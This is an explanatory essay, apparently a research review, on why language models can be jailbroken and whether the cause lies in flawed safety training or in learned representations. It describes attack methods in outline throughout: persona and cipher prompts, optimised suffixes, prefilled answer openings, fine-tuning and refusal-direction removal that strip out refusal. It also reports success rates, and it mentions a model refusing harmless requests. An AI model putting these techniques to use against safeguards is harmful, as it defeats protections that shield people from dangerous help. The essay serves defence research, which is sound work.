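# Why language models can be jailbroken: flaws of safety training or properties of learned representations, and what each answer implies for defence research

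## Background: safety training, jailbreaks and what happens inside a model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with one of these requests. Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work. Some blame correctable faults in the training that teaches refusal, while others blame the way models encode text internally, which would also explain why an attack made for one model often works on another.

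### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

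Researchers call the numbers in these intermediate vectors activations. The model computes them anew for every prompt, using its parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 8,192. A representation is the vector of activations that a model uses to encode an input at a given layer. Researchers often take it from the last token of the prompt, because only that token's vector can draw on the whole prompt.

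The later layers compute only from these vectors. If a reworded harmful prompt produces activations close to those of a harmless one, the rest of the model will tend to process it as harmless, even when the harm is obvious to a human reader. Much of the argument about representations concerns how often this happens and whether training can prevent it.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train language models in stages. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), illustrates these stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of raw internet text of mixed quality. This gives it most of its abilities, including some its developer does not want it to have. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on a much smaller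 set of good example answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It applies the same methods to harmful requests paired with refusals, or to comparisons in which the refusal is rated higher. Developers also put each conversation in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and the model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests within that format.

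A language model therefore generates a refusal the same way it generates any other output. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer when the prompt resembles the harmful requests in the training data. Unless the developer adds a separate filter, the system does not check requests against a list of forbidden topics. Safety training also does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining, and NIST notes that attackers can later target these safety interventions to recover the harmful capabilities.

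### Jailbreaks and their kinds

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack on a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid, as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The paper distinguishes this from older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make errors. A jailbroken model need not be making an error in that sense, since it may be competently doing what its developer tried to prevent. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker enters prompts into the model directly, and separates them from attacks that remove refusal by altering the model's parameters.

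Three broad kinds matter for the argument about causes.

- Persona-style jailbreaks are written in natural language. They put the request inside a role, a story or some other framing that makes compliance look fitting.
- Cipher-style jailbreaks re-encode the text of the request, so that it no longer looks like the harmful requests the model saw in safety training, although a capable model can still decode it.
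- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program finds and appends to the request.

Anyone with a chat window can try a persona or a cipher. The standard search for a suffix uses the model's parameters to decide which tokens to change. Attackers therefore usually run it on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and then try the suffix on other models.

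### How researchers measure success

Early studies mostly measured whether the model refused. Wei and colleagues labelled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They deliberately did not judge the quality of the answer, because they were studying how to get past refusal. Other studies automated the check by searching each answer for stock apologies and counting any answer without one as a successful jailbreak.

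Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak can be badly misleading, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. One published attack, which translated requests into a little-used language, had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help anyone.

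Their remedy was a judge, a second language model that reads the original forbidden request together with the answer and grades the answer. It decides whether the model refused (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

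A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that does not refuse, is moderately specific (0.5) and fully convincing (1) scores 0.75. An answer that agrees to help but offers nothing useful also scores 0.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to grade 1,361 answers from four models, obtained with 17 jailbreak methods, and used the median grade as the correct score. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the scores by 0.484 on average, nearly half the scale, while the judge was off by 0.012. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.846), but the phrase search's ranking correlated negatively with it (−0.394).

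The gap is so large because jailbreaks that get past refusal often make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues separated the two effects by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any fall in score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to do the most damage to Dolphin's answers. The same pattern appeared when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and tested GPT-4o on them. The models of 2024 were still not safe. An attacker who picked the best method for each request would have averaged 0.95 or more on all three safety-trained models they tested, although no single method averaged much above 0.74 on any of them.

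A single answer is also a poor sample. Angell and colleagues draw ten answers to each jailbreak, score each with the StrongREJECT judge and summarise the scores in two ways. Jailbreak strength is the mean of the ten. Jailbreak success is the maximum. Some invented scores show how far these can part from each other, and from a count of non-refusals:

| Invented jailbreak | Scores of ten answers | Non-refusals | Strength (mean) | Success (maximum) |
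|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four refusals at 0; three empty answers at 0; then 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.175 | 1 |
| B | ten half-useful answers at 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | ten empty answers at 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

C is worthless, yet it ties with B and ranks above A on a count of non-refusals. B ranks highest on strength because it switches refusal off every time. A ranks highest on success, and an attacker who can ask ten times and recognise a good answer would also prefer it. The spread in A is plausible, since nearly one prompt in five in the data of Angell and colleagues drew both an answer scoring 0 and an answer scoring 1.

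The maximum also has a weakness, because a single mistake by the judge can raise it, while the mean barely changes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in fifty, the false alarm rate under the maximum is 2% with one answer per prompt, about 18% with ten, and close to 100% with several hundred. Some attacks rely on this kind of repetition, making up to 10,000 attempts per request, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge errors account for part of their reported success. The paper compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance across different attacks and models.

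That result is limited because people labelled only answers that a small, fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges also did not include the larger rubric-based version that Angell and colleagues used. Still, people found a good part of the flagged answers harmless, despite instructions to count a compliant answer as harmful even if its technical content was wrong. Published success rates are best treated as rough estimates, especially those that rest on many attempts.

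### Transfer between models

An attack transfers when it was made for or found on one model and also works on another. This lets an attacker prepare a jailbreak on an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and then use it on a commercial model whose parameters are secret. NIST observes that the same techniques for getting around restrictions often work on different kinds of model, even when the restrictions differ.

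Jailbreaks that transfer from one model to another offer a clue to why jailbreaks work. A persona that works on two models is unsurprising, since both learned from human writing in which people play roles. Transfer is harder to explain for an optimised suffix, because the search adjusted it token by token to one model's parameters. If the suffix also works on another company's model, which has different parameters, training data and safety training, the two models probably share whatever it exploits.

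The same puzzle arose earlier with image classifiers. One line of work, cited in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), found that different models tend to learn the same fragile features. For language models, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports signs that quite different jailbreaks share a mechanism. The final version of Angell and colleagues' study of 20 models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similar internal encodings.

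Jailbreaks do not always transfer between models, however, and any explanation of transfer has to account for the failures. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports that transferable image jailbreaks were extremely difficult to obtain across more than 40 models that take both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* tries to explain why text jailbreaks transfer more easily. A weakness that models share also need not lie in their representations. Developers use similar safety training methods and probably similar examples of what to refuse, so two models could have the same gap in their training for that reason alone.

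How developers should spend money and effort on defence depends on which explanation is right. If jailbreaks exploit correctable features of safety training, broader data and better objectives should reduce them. If they exploit the model's learned representations, training on more examples of refusal without changing those representations will leave the weakness in place. Developers would then have to change the representations through training or rely on external safeguards, such as a separate classifier that screens prompts and answers. Angell and colleagues argue for external safeguards. Wei and colleagues, who attribute jailbreaks to safety training, call for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, so a crude filter would not be enough. The choice between changing the representations and adding external safeguards matters most for open-weight models, because anyone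 who runs one on their own machine can leave out the external classifier, leaving only the protection trained into the parameters.

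## What the two explanations claim, and what would tell them apart

Safety training adjusts the parameters that compute a model's representations, so every jailbreak involves both the training and the representations. Asking what a developer would have to change to stop jailbreaks is easier than deciding which of the two a jailbreak exploits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) surveys theories that treat causes in this way, as things that can be changed in order to change their effects.

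### Two counterfactual claims

The surface-level explanation attributes jailbreaks to correctable features of safety training, such as its data, objective or depth. It implies that a developer could remove the weakness by changing only the safety training and keeping the pretrained encoding. The representation-level explanation attributes jailbreaks to the encoding, and implies that no change to safety training would remove the weakness unless the encoding changed too.

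Let E stand for a way of encoding inputs, S for a way of doing safety training, and V(E, S) for the average strength of the best jailbreaks an attacker can find against the resulting model. E₀ is the encoding that pretraining produced. Only models that still answer harmless requests count, since a model that refused everything would score zero and be useless. The two claims are then

$$\text{Surface-level: } V(E_0, S) \approx 0 \text{ for some } S$$

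$$\text{Representation-level: } V(E_0, S) \gg 0 \text{ for every } S, \text{ but } V(E, S) \approx 0 \text{ for some other } E \text{ and some } S$$

If V stayed high for every encoding and every kind of safety training, neither claim would be true, and no training method would be enough.

Both claims assume that a developer can change safety training without changing the encoding. Any training that changes a model's behaviour also changes some of its activations, so the encoding can't stay exactly the same. It is more useful to count the encoding as unchanged if the model still places the same inputs close together and stores the same information in the same places.

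Ordinary post-training (everything after pretraining, including safety training) seems to come fairly close to this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped where Llama 3.1 8B processes facts by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recording which copies switched the model's verdict. The maps for the base model (before post-training) and the chat model correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Activations copied from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

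### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Angell and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to a "more fundamental flaw" in representations. In this debate, the word "fundamental" can mean at least three things:

- **Deep:** the weakness lies in how the intermediate layers encode inputs.
- **Common:** many models have the same weakness.
- **Unavoidable:** any model would have some weakness of this kind, however its developer trained it.

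A deep weakness can be specific to one model. If one developer's pretraining data consistently misused a slang word for a weapon, the model might encode that word as a kitchen tool. Other companies' models might not share this fault, and cleaner data would have prevented it. Angell and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher-style ones, and they attribute the success of cipher-style jailbreaks to quirks of individual models.

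A weakness that several models share is not necessarily deep, since their developers may have left the same gap in their refusal data. Training may also be able to remove it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried a popular role-play jailbreak on 32 harmful requests. It worked on 97% of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But for every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the other jailbreaks worked on Claude, so training had removed one weakness that the other two models shared and left many others.

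A weakness can be unavoidable without coming from a model's learned representations. If a model gives every token a probability above zero and the software samples from all of them, an attacker who repeats a request often enough will eventually get a harmful answer, though this could take an impractically large number of attempts. The cause is the random sampling, however the model represents the request. An unavoidable weakness also need not be shared between models, as it must be for a jailbreak to transfer. Every model could have a jailbreak that fails on all the others, so a proof that every model has some weakness would not show that any two models share one.

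Evidence for one meaning therefore does not support the others. Transfer is direct evidence that a weakness is common. Showing that it is deep requires experiments on the model's internals, and showing that it is unavoidable requires either a proof or a long record of failed attempts to train it away.

### Why an internal correlate settles nothing

A model computes its answer from its activations, so if it refuses one prompt and answers another, the activations for the two prompts must differ somewhere. This holds whether a jailbreak exploits a flawed encoding or works only because the developer left ciphers out of the safety data. Finding such a difference is therefore not evidence for the representation-level explanation.

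Researchers often look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input or answer from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper shows a similar effect in BERT, an older language model. With BERT's learned parameters replaced by random ones, a probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network as a control.

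Even an accurate probe on a trained model has limited value, since later layers may ignore the information it reads. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to separate three kinds of evidence:

- **Association:** certain activations predict refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is readable from a layer. It does not show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both.
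- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows a causal effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have produced a refusal. This explains that one case and does not automatically carry over to others.

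Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often present evidence of one kind as if it supported the next, stronger claim.

All three kinds of evidence concern a finished model, but the two explanations of jailbreaks disagree about what would have happened if its developer had trained it differently. Suppose a researcher stops a jailbreak by pushing the activations at layer 15 in some direction. The jailbreak's effect evidently passes through layer 15, but better safety data might have taught the model to make the same push by itself, in which case the surface-level explanation is right. The only way to find out is to retrain the model.

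### Two thought experiments

In the first thought experiment, a developer gives one pretrained model ideal safety training. So that the definition doesn't settle the question, "ideal" means only that the training is free of the faults that surface-level accounts describe. It never rewards the model for complying with a harmful request, it covers every form of request the model can understand, and it affects the whole answer, not just the opening words. The training is not allowed to rebuild the model's encoding.

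The representation-level explanation predicts that this will fail, and a little mathematics shows what the failure would look like. Let h(x) be the activations that the later layers receive for a prompt x, and r(x) the probability that the model refuses it. If the later layers can change that probability by at most L per unit of distance between activations, then for any two prompts x and y

$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le L \, \lVert h(x) - h(y) \rVert$$

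Suppose L, the maximum rate at which refusal probability can change with distance between activations, is 5. If a disguised harmful request and a harmless one have activations 0.02 apart, their refusal probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that refuses the harmful request 95% of the time must then refuse the harmless one at least 85% of the time. Safety training could stop such jailbreaks only by making the model refuse ordinary users' harmless requests too.

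Language models do sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a model called SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style or to help advertise nappies. These refusals don't prove that the model's learned representations are flawed, since clumsy safety training could also produce them.

Safety training can increase L in the inequality, making the model react sharply to small differences, so closeness between representations proves little by itself. The representation-level explanation also needs a reason why training cannot make the model sensitive enough in the right places. A model that answers a disguised request competently must have encoded what it asks for, so the explanation has to be that the model encodes the request's content but does not encode its harmfulness in a form that safety training can reliably connect to refusal.

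This test also separates accounts that seem similar. Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to conflicting objectives and gaps in safety training's coverage, but they argue that existing methods would leave exploitable weaknesses even if developers applied them perfectly. They suggest that fully resolving the conflicting objectives may require building human values into pretraining. If so, changing safety training alone would not be enough, contrary to what the surface-level explanation predicts.

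Some evidence suggests that changing pretraining helps. *Beyond Safe Data* built regular safety reflections into pretraining, and the success rate of attacks on the base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in another version. These results don't show whether the encoding changed in the relevant way, or whether later safety training could have done as well on the original model.

In the second thought experiment, two models with different encodings receive identical safety training. The models need to be equally capable, because a weaker model may resist a jailbreak by failing to understand it. One cipher-style jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' tests worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were neither refusals nor harmful, because it mostly could not read the cipher.

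| Thought experiment | Surface-level prediction | Representation-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One pretrained model receives ideal safety training and keeps its encoding | Jailbreaks stop working, and the model still answers harmless requests | Jailbreaks keep working, or stop only because the model also refuses many harmless requests |
| Two equally capable models with different encodings receive identical safety training | The same jailbreaks work on both, so attacks transfer well | Different jailbreaks work on each, so attacks transfer poorly |

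Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for the second experiment. Two models from one family usually share much of their pretraining data and safety training, so attacks on one should transfer well to the other under either explanation. Models from different companies usually differ in both. A clean test would vary the encoding and the safety training separately.

### A feature that safety training created

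The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations whose strength governs whether the model refuses. A jailbreak that works by weakening this direction is hard to assign to just one explanation. It works through the model's representations, but if safety training created the direction, different safety training might have created a refusal mechanism that is harder to disrupt.

Du and colleagues looked for refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction left it at 95%. By contrast, the base model's direction for whether a statement is true controlled the chat model about as well as the chat model's own. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves how the model represents truth but changes its refusal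 direction.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It suggests that the refusal direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training only makes use of it. The paper took refusal directions from chat models and measured how closely the corresponding base models' activations matched them. In all four pairs of models, the match was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

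The two results can both be true if a base model separates harmful from harmless requests along some direction without using it to refuse anything. The 2024 result is what Joshi and colleagues call an association, while Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's direction controls the chat model. However, their base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so any refusal direction taken from it is a rough estimate. The direction did affect a partly trained version of the model, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the direction was added.

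Other evidence suggests that post-training does create some refusal features. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a tool that learns one dictionary of features for both. They showed that an earlier version of the tool often labelled features as new in the chat model when the base model had them too. After correcting for this, they still found features specific to the chat model that affected its behaviour, including several that respond to different reasons for refusing.

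The counterfactual test applies here too, because it doesn't depend on where the feature sits. If a developer could make refusal robust by training a better feature on top of the same pretrained encoding, the surface-level explanation is correct, even though the feature is internal. If pretraining supplied the part that recognises harm and safety training only connected it to refusal, the correct explanation depends on which part the jailbreak defeats. A jailbreak that breaks the connection exploits a flaw in safety training. A jailbreak that stops the model from recognising harm is a better candidate for the representation-level explanation, provided that no safety training could teach the model to recognise that harm.

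Defences can also combine training with changes to representations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a method that removes the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn to refuse without depending on it. This is a weight-level safeguard (a defence trained into the model's parameters) that acts directly on a representation.

### Whether the explanations are compatible

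The two explanations may not conflict, because both can correctly describe the same failure at different levels. For example, a developer might report that the safety data contained no ciphers, while an interpretability researcher might report that ciphered requests barely activate the refusal direction. Even at one level, experiments on activations do not always single out one explanation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing either of two properties from a model's activations has the same effect on its behaviour, the experiment cannot show which property was responsible.

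The two explanations describe jailbreaks in compatible ways, but they make different predictions about whether cipher jailbreaks will still work after the developer adds ciphers to the safety data and leaves the encoding unchanged. If training on a few ciphers also protects the model against ciphers it has never seen, more varied safety data is worth adding. If each round of training stops only the ciphers it includes, the developer will always be behind attackers and needs another kind of defence.

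A jailbreak may also need both a gap in the data and a particular encoding, so that removing either would stop it. Under the definitions above, this is a surface-level weakness, because better safety training would be enough to fix it. Better safety training may still not be the best defence, since changing the encoding or adding a classifier might take fewer resources. Ideal safety training might also exist in principle but take far too many resources to find, in which case the developer would have to act much as if the representation-level explanation were true.

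### The argument for external safeguards

The case that Angell and colleagues make for external safeguards has four steps:

1. Jailbreaks transfer between models with similar representations.
2. So the weakness that jailbreaks exploit lies in those representations.
3. Safeguards trained into a model's parameters leave the weakness in place.
4. So defence research should favour safeguards outside the model.

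The transfer of jailbreaks between similar models does not by itself show that jailbreaks exploit learned representations. Angell and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models encode inputs, and they predict that similar models will therefore share jailbreaks. Confirming this prediction supports the hypothesis only if rival explanations predict something else. But shared gaps in safety training could also make attacks transfer, if models with similar representations tend to have similar safety training. Similarity alone also does not explain why some pairs of dissimilar models showed good transfer, although no pair of highly similar models showed poor transfer.

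To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred better between the models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also made one model behave more like the other, so the experiment changed more than the representations.

The claim about weight-level safeguards could mean either that current safety training leaves the flawed representations in place or that no training could repair them. Angell and colleagues argue that however firmly a model refuses harmful requests, an attacker can always train an imitation of it on its harmless answers and use the imitation to prepare jailbreaks. This would help attackers, but it doesn't show that training could never leave them fewer jailbreaks to find. If training can repair representations,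 the argument supports research on repairing them at least as much as it supports external safeguards.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that an external safeguard does not share the weakness. Many such safeguards are classifiers built from language models, with learned representations of their own. If a classifier encodes text much as the answering model does, a jailbreak that works on one may work on the other. And if some weakness is unavoidable in any model, the classifier has one too. The classifier can still help if its weakness differs from the answering model's, because an attacker then needs a single prompt that exploits both.

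## Explanations from safety training: conflicting goals, gaps in coverage and shallow depth

If flaws in safety training make models vulnerable to jailbreaks, developers need to know which feature of the training to correct. Researchers have blamed three features. The first is the objective, which rewards a model for things besides refusing. The second is the data, which cover fewer kinds of prompt than the model can understand. The third is depth, because the training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer.

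### Competing objectives

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt for which these goals favour different answers.

One attack instructs the model to open its answer with an eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. Pretraining then makes the model more likely to continue than to refuse, because a refusal rarely comes straight after an eager agreement in ordinary text. Another attack restricts the words the model can use to refuse.

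To check these mechanisms, Wei and colleagues compared each attack with a near-copy that lacked the supposed cause. With GPT-4, the attack that dictates the reply's opening worked on seven of 32 harmful requests (22%), and a version with a neutral opening worked on two (6%). These counts are small, and neither version worked on Claude. The evidence is better for the attack that restricts the reply's wording, which worked on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude. A version that encouraged typical refusals worked on none with either model. These tests were indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' parameters and training data secret.

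Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. The objective for InstructGPT rewarded good answers, but it also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Without the last penalty, there is a standard formula for the ideal result of such training. Let h be a harmful answer to a prompt x, r a refusal, and π₀ the model before this stage of training. If refusing earns a reward higher by Δ, and β sets the price of drifting, the trained model π satisfies

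$$\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi(r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(r \mid x)} \, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the original model's odds of complying by a fixed factor. Suppose this factor is 1/10,000. If the original model's odds are 10 to 1 in favour of complying with a plain harmful request, the trained model's odds are 1,000 to 1 against. But if an attacker finds wording for which the original odds are a million to 1 in favour, the trained model's odds are still 100 to 1 in favour.

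Under the same formula, a developer could defeat any given prompt by raising Δ or lowering β, although a lower β also lets the model lose more of the abilities that users want. The conflict would be permanent only if attackers could always find wording that shifts the odds further, which Wei and colleagues did not show.

### Mismatched generalisation

The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data are much larger and more varied than safety data, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not cover. It may answer a request that draws on one of these abilities, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English.

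Ciphers are the clearest example. The cipher that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude, so the weakness appeared along with the ability to read the cipher. But the unfamiliar form of the requests explains only part of the attack's success. When only the request was in cipher and the answer was in plain text, the attack worked on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written of its answer influences whether it then refuses.

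The most successful attacks combined both mechanisms. The best worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and did about as well on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. In a small test on one open-weight OpenAI model, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) similarly found that combining familiar kinds of attack defeated safety training more often than using one alone.

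Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4's instruction-following examples probably contained few ciphers either, yet it followed instructions written in cipher. Wei and colleagues observe that instruction following generalised further than refusal did, and missing data alone doesn't explain that difference. Perhaps pretraining already favours answering requests, so the model has less to learn from instruction training. The representation-level explanation is that the model encodes the content of a ciphered request but doesn't encode its harmfulness in a usable form, and these experiments can't rule that out.

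### Whether safety has to match capability

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode a cipher can't flag a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle too. Larger models also gain abilities that are hard to predict. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in one simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to. Because attackers can combine abilities, the number of possible attacks grows faster than the number of abilities.

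An exception to this argument is that a weak filter could stop cipher jailbreaks by blocking everything it can't read, though this would also block honest uses of ciphers. Blocking unreadable text would not stop a plain-language jailbreak that the filter misclassifies.

Wei and colleagues describe jailbreaks as inherent to how developers currently train models. Their explanation still concerns safety training rather than representations, because they blame the objective and the data, and a developer can change both. Whether the flaw is incidental depends on how well refusal generalises. If developers have to supply new examples for every new ability, they can correct each gap once they find it, but there will always be more. In that case the flaw would last as long as developers train models this way, even though it would be incidental to language models in general.

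### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

Refusals from the models of that time were very uniform. Llama 2 7B Chat began its responses to 96.1% of a benchmark's 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and a version of Gemma 7B used a single stock opening for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues started the responses of both base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models what usually follows a refusal. Safety training could therefore appear to succeed by making those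 opening words more likely and changing almost nothing else.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer to the chat model and the base model one token at a time and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

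$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary and y with the subscript <k is the part of the answer before position k. As an invented example, suppose a model can only start refusing or carry on. If the chat model starts to refuse with probability 0.99 at the first position and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities twenty tokens later are 0.06 and 0.05, it is about 0.001.

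In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that base and chat models also become more alike as an answer goes on when safety is not at stake, so this pattern alone doesn't show that safety training is faulty.

The way developers train models gives some reason to expect shallow alignment. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful answer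 is rare, but anything that supplies the first token makes it likely again.

If alignment is shallow, several kinds of attack should work because they keep the model from opening with a refusal. The most direct is prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, because the attacker writes part of the answer instead of crafting a prompt, but it isolates the effect of depth. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never gave harmful answers without an attack, yet it did so 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% after forty. Searches for optimised suffixes usually aim only to make the model likely to begin by agreeing, which would be a poor goal if models readily went on to refuse. Unusual sampling settings can also occasionally miss the stock refusal, and little else then prevents a harmful answer.

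Qi and colleagues also studied attacks that retrain the model. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. To test whether those tokens were responsible, they repeated the retraining with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens' probabilities close to their original values. After full retraining, 88.9% of Llama's answers were harmful without the penalty and 4.6% with it. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. This experiment is better evidence for shallow alignment than the divergence measurements, though it concerns attacks that change the model's parameters.

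### Training a model to recover

If shallow safety training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, and half the time they trained it to begin its refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

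| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Five prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (two benchmarks) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (two benchmarks) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

Retraining reduced the model's general usefulness only slightly. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. But the experiment covered one small model, and every prefilled opening was shorter than the longest ones in the training data. Optimised suffixes still worked nearly one time in five, and Qi and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the new training might do better.

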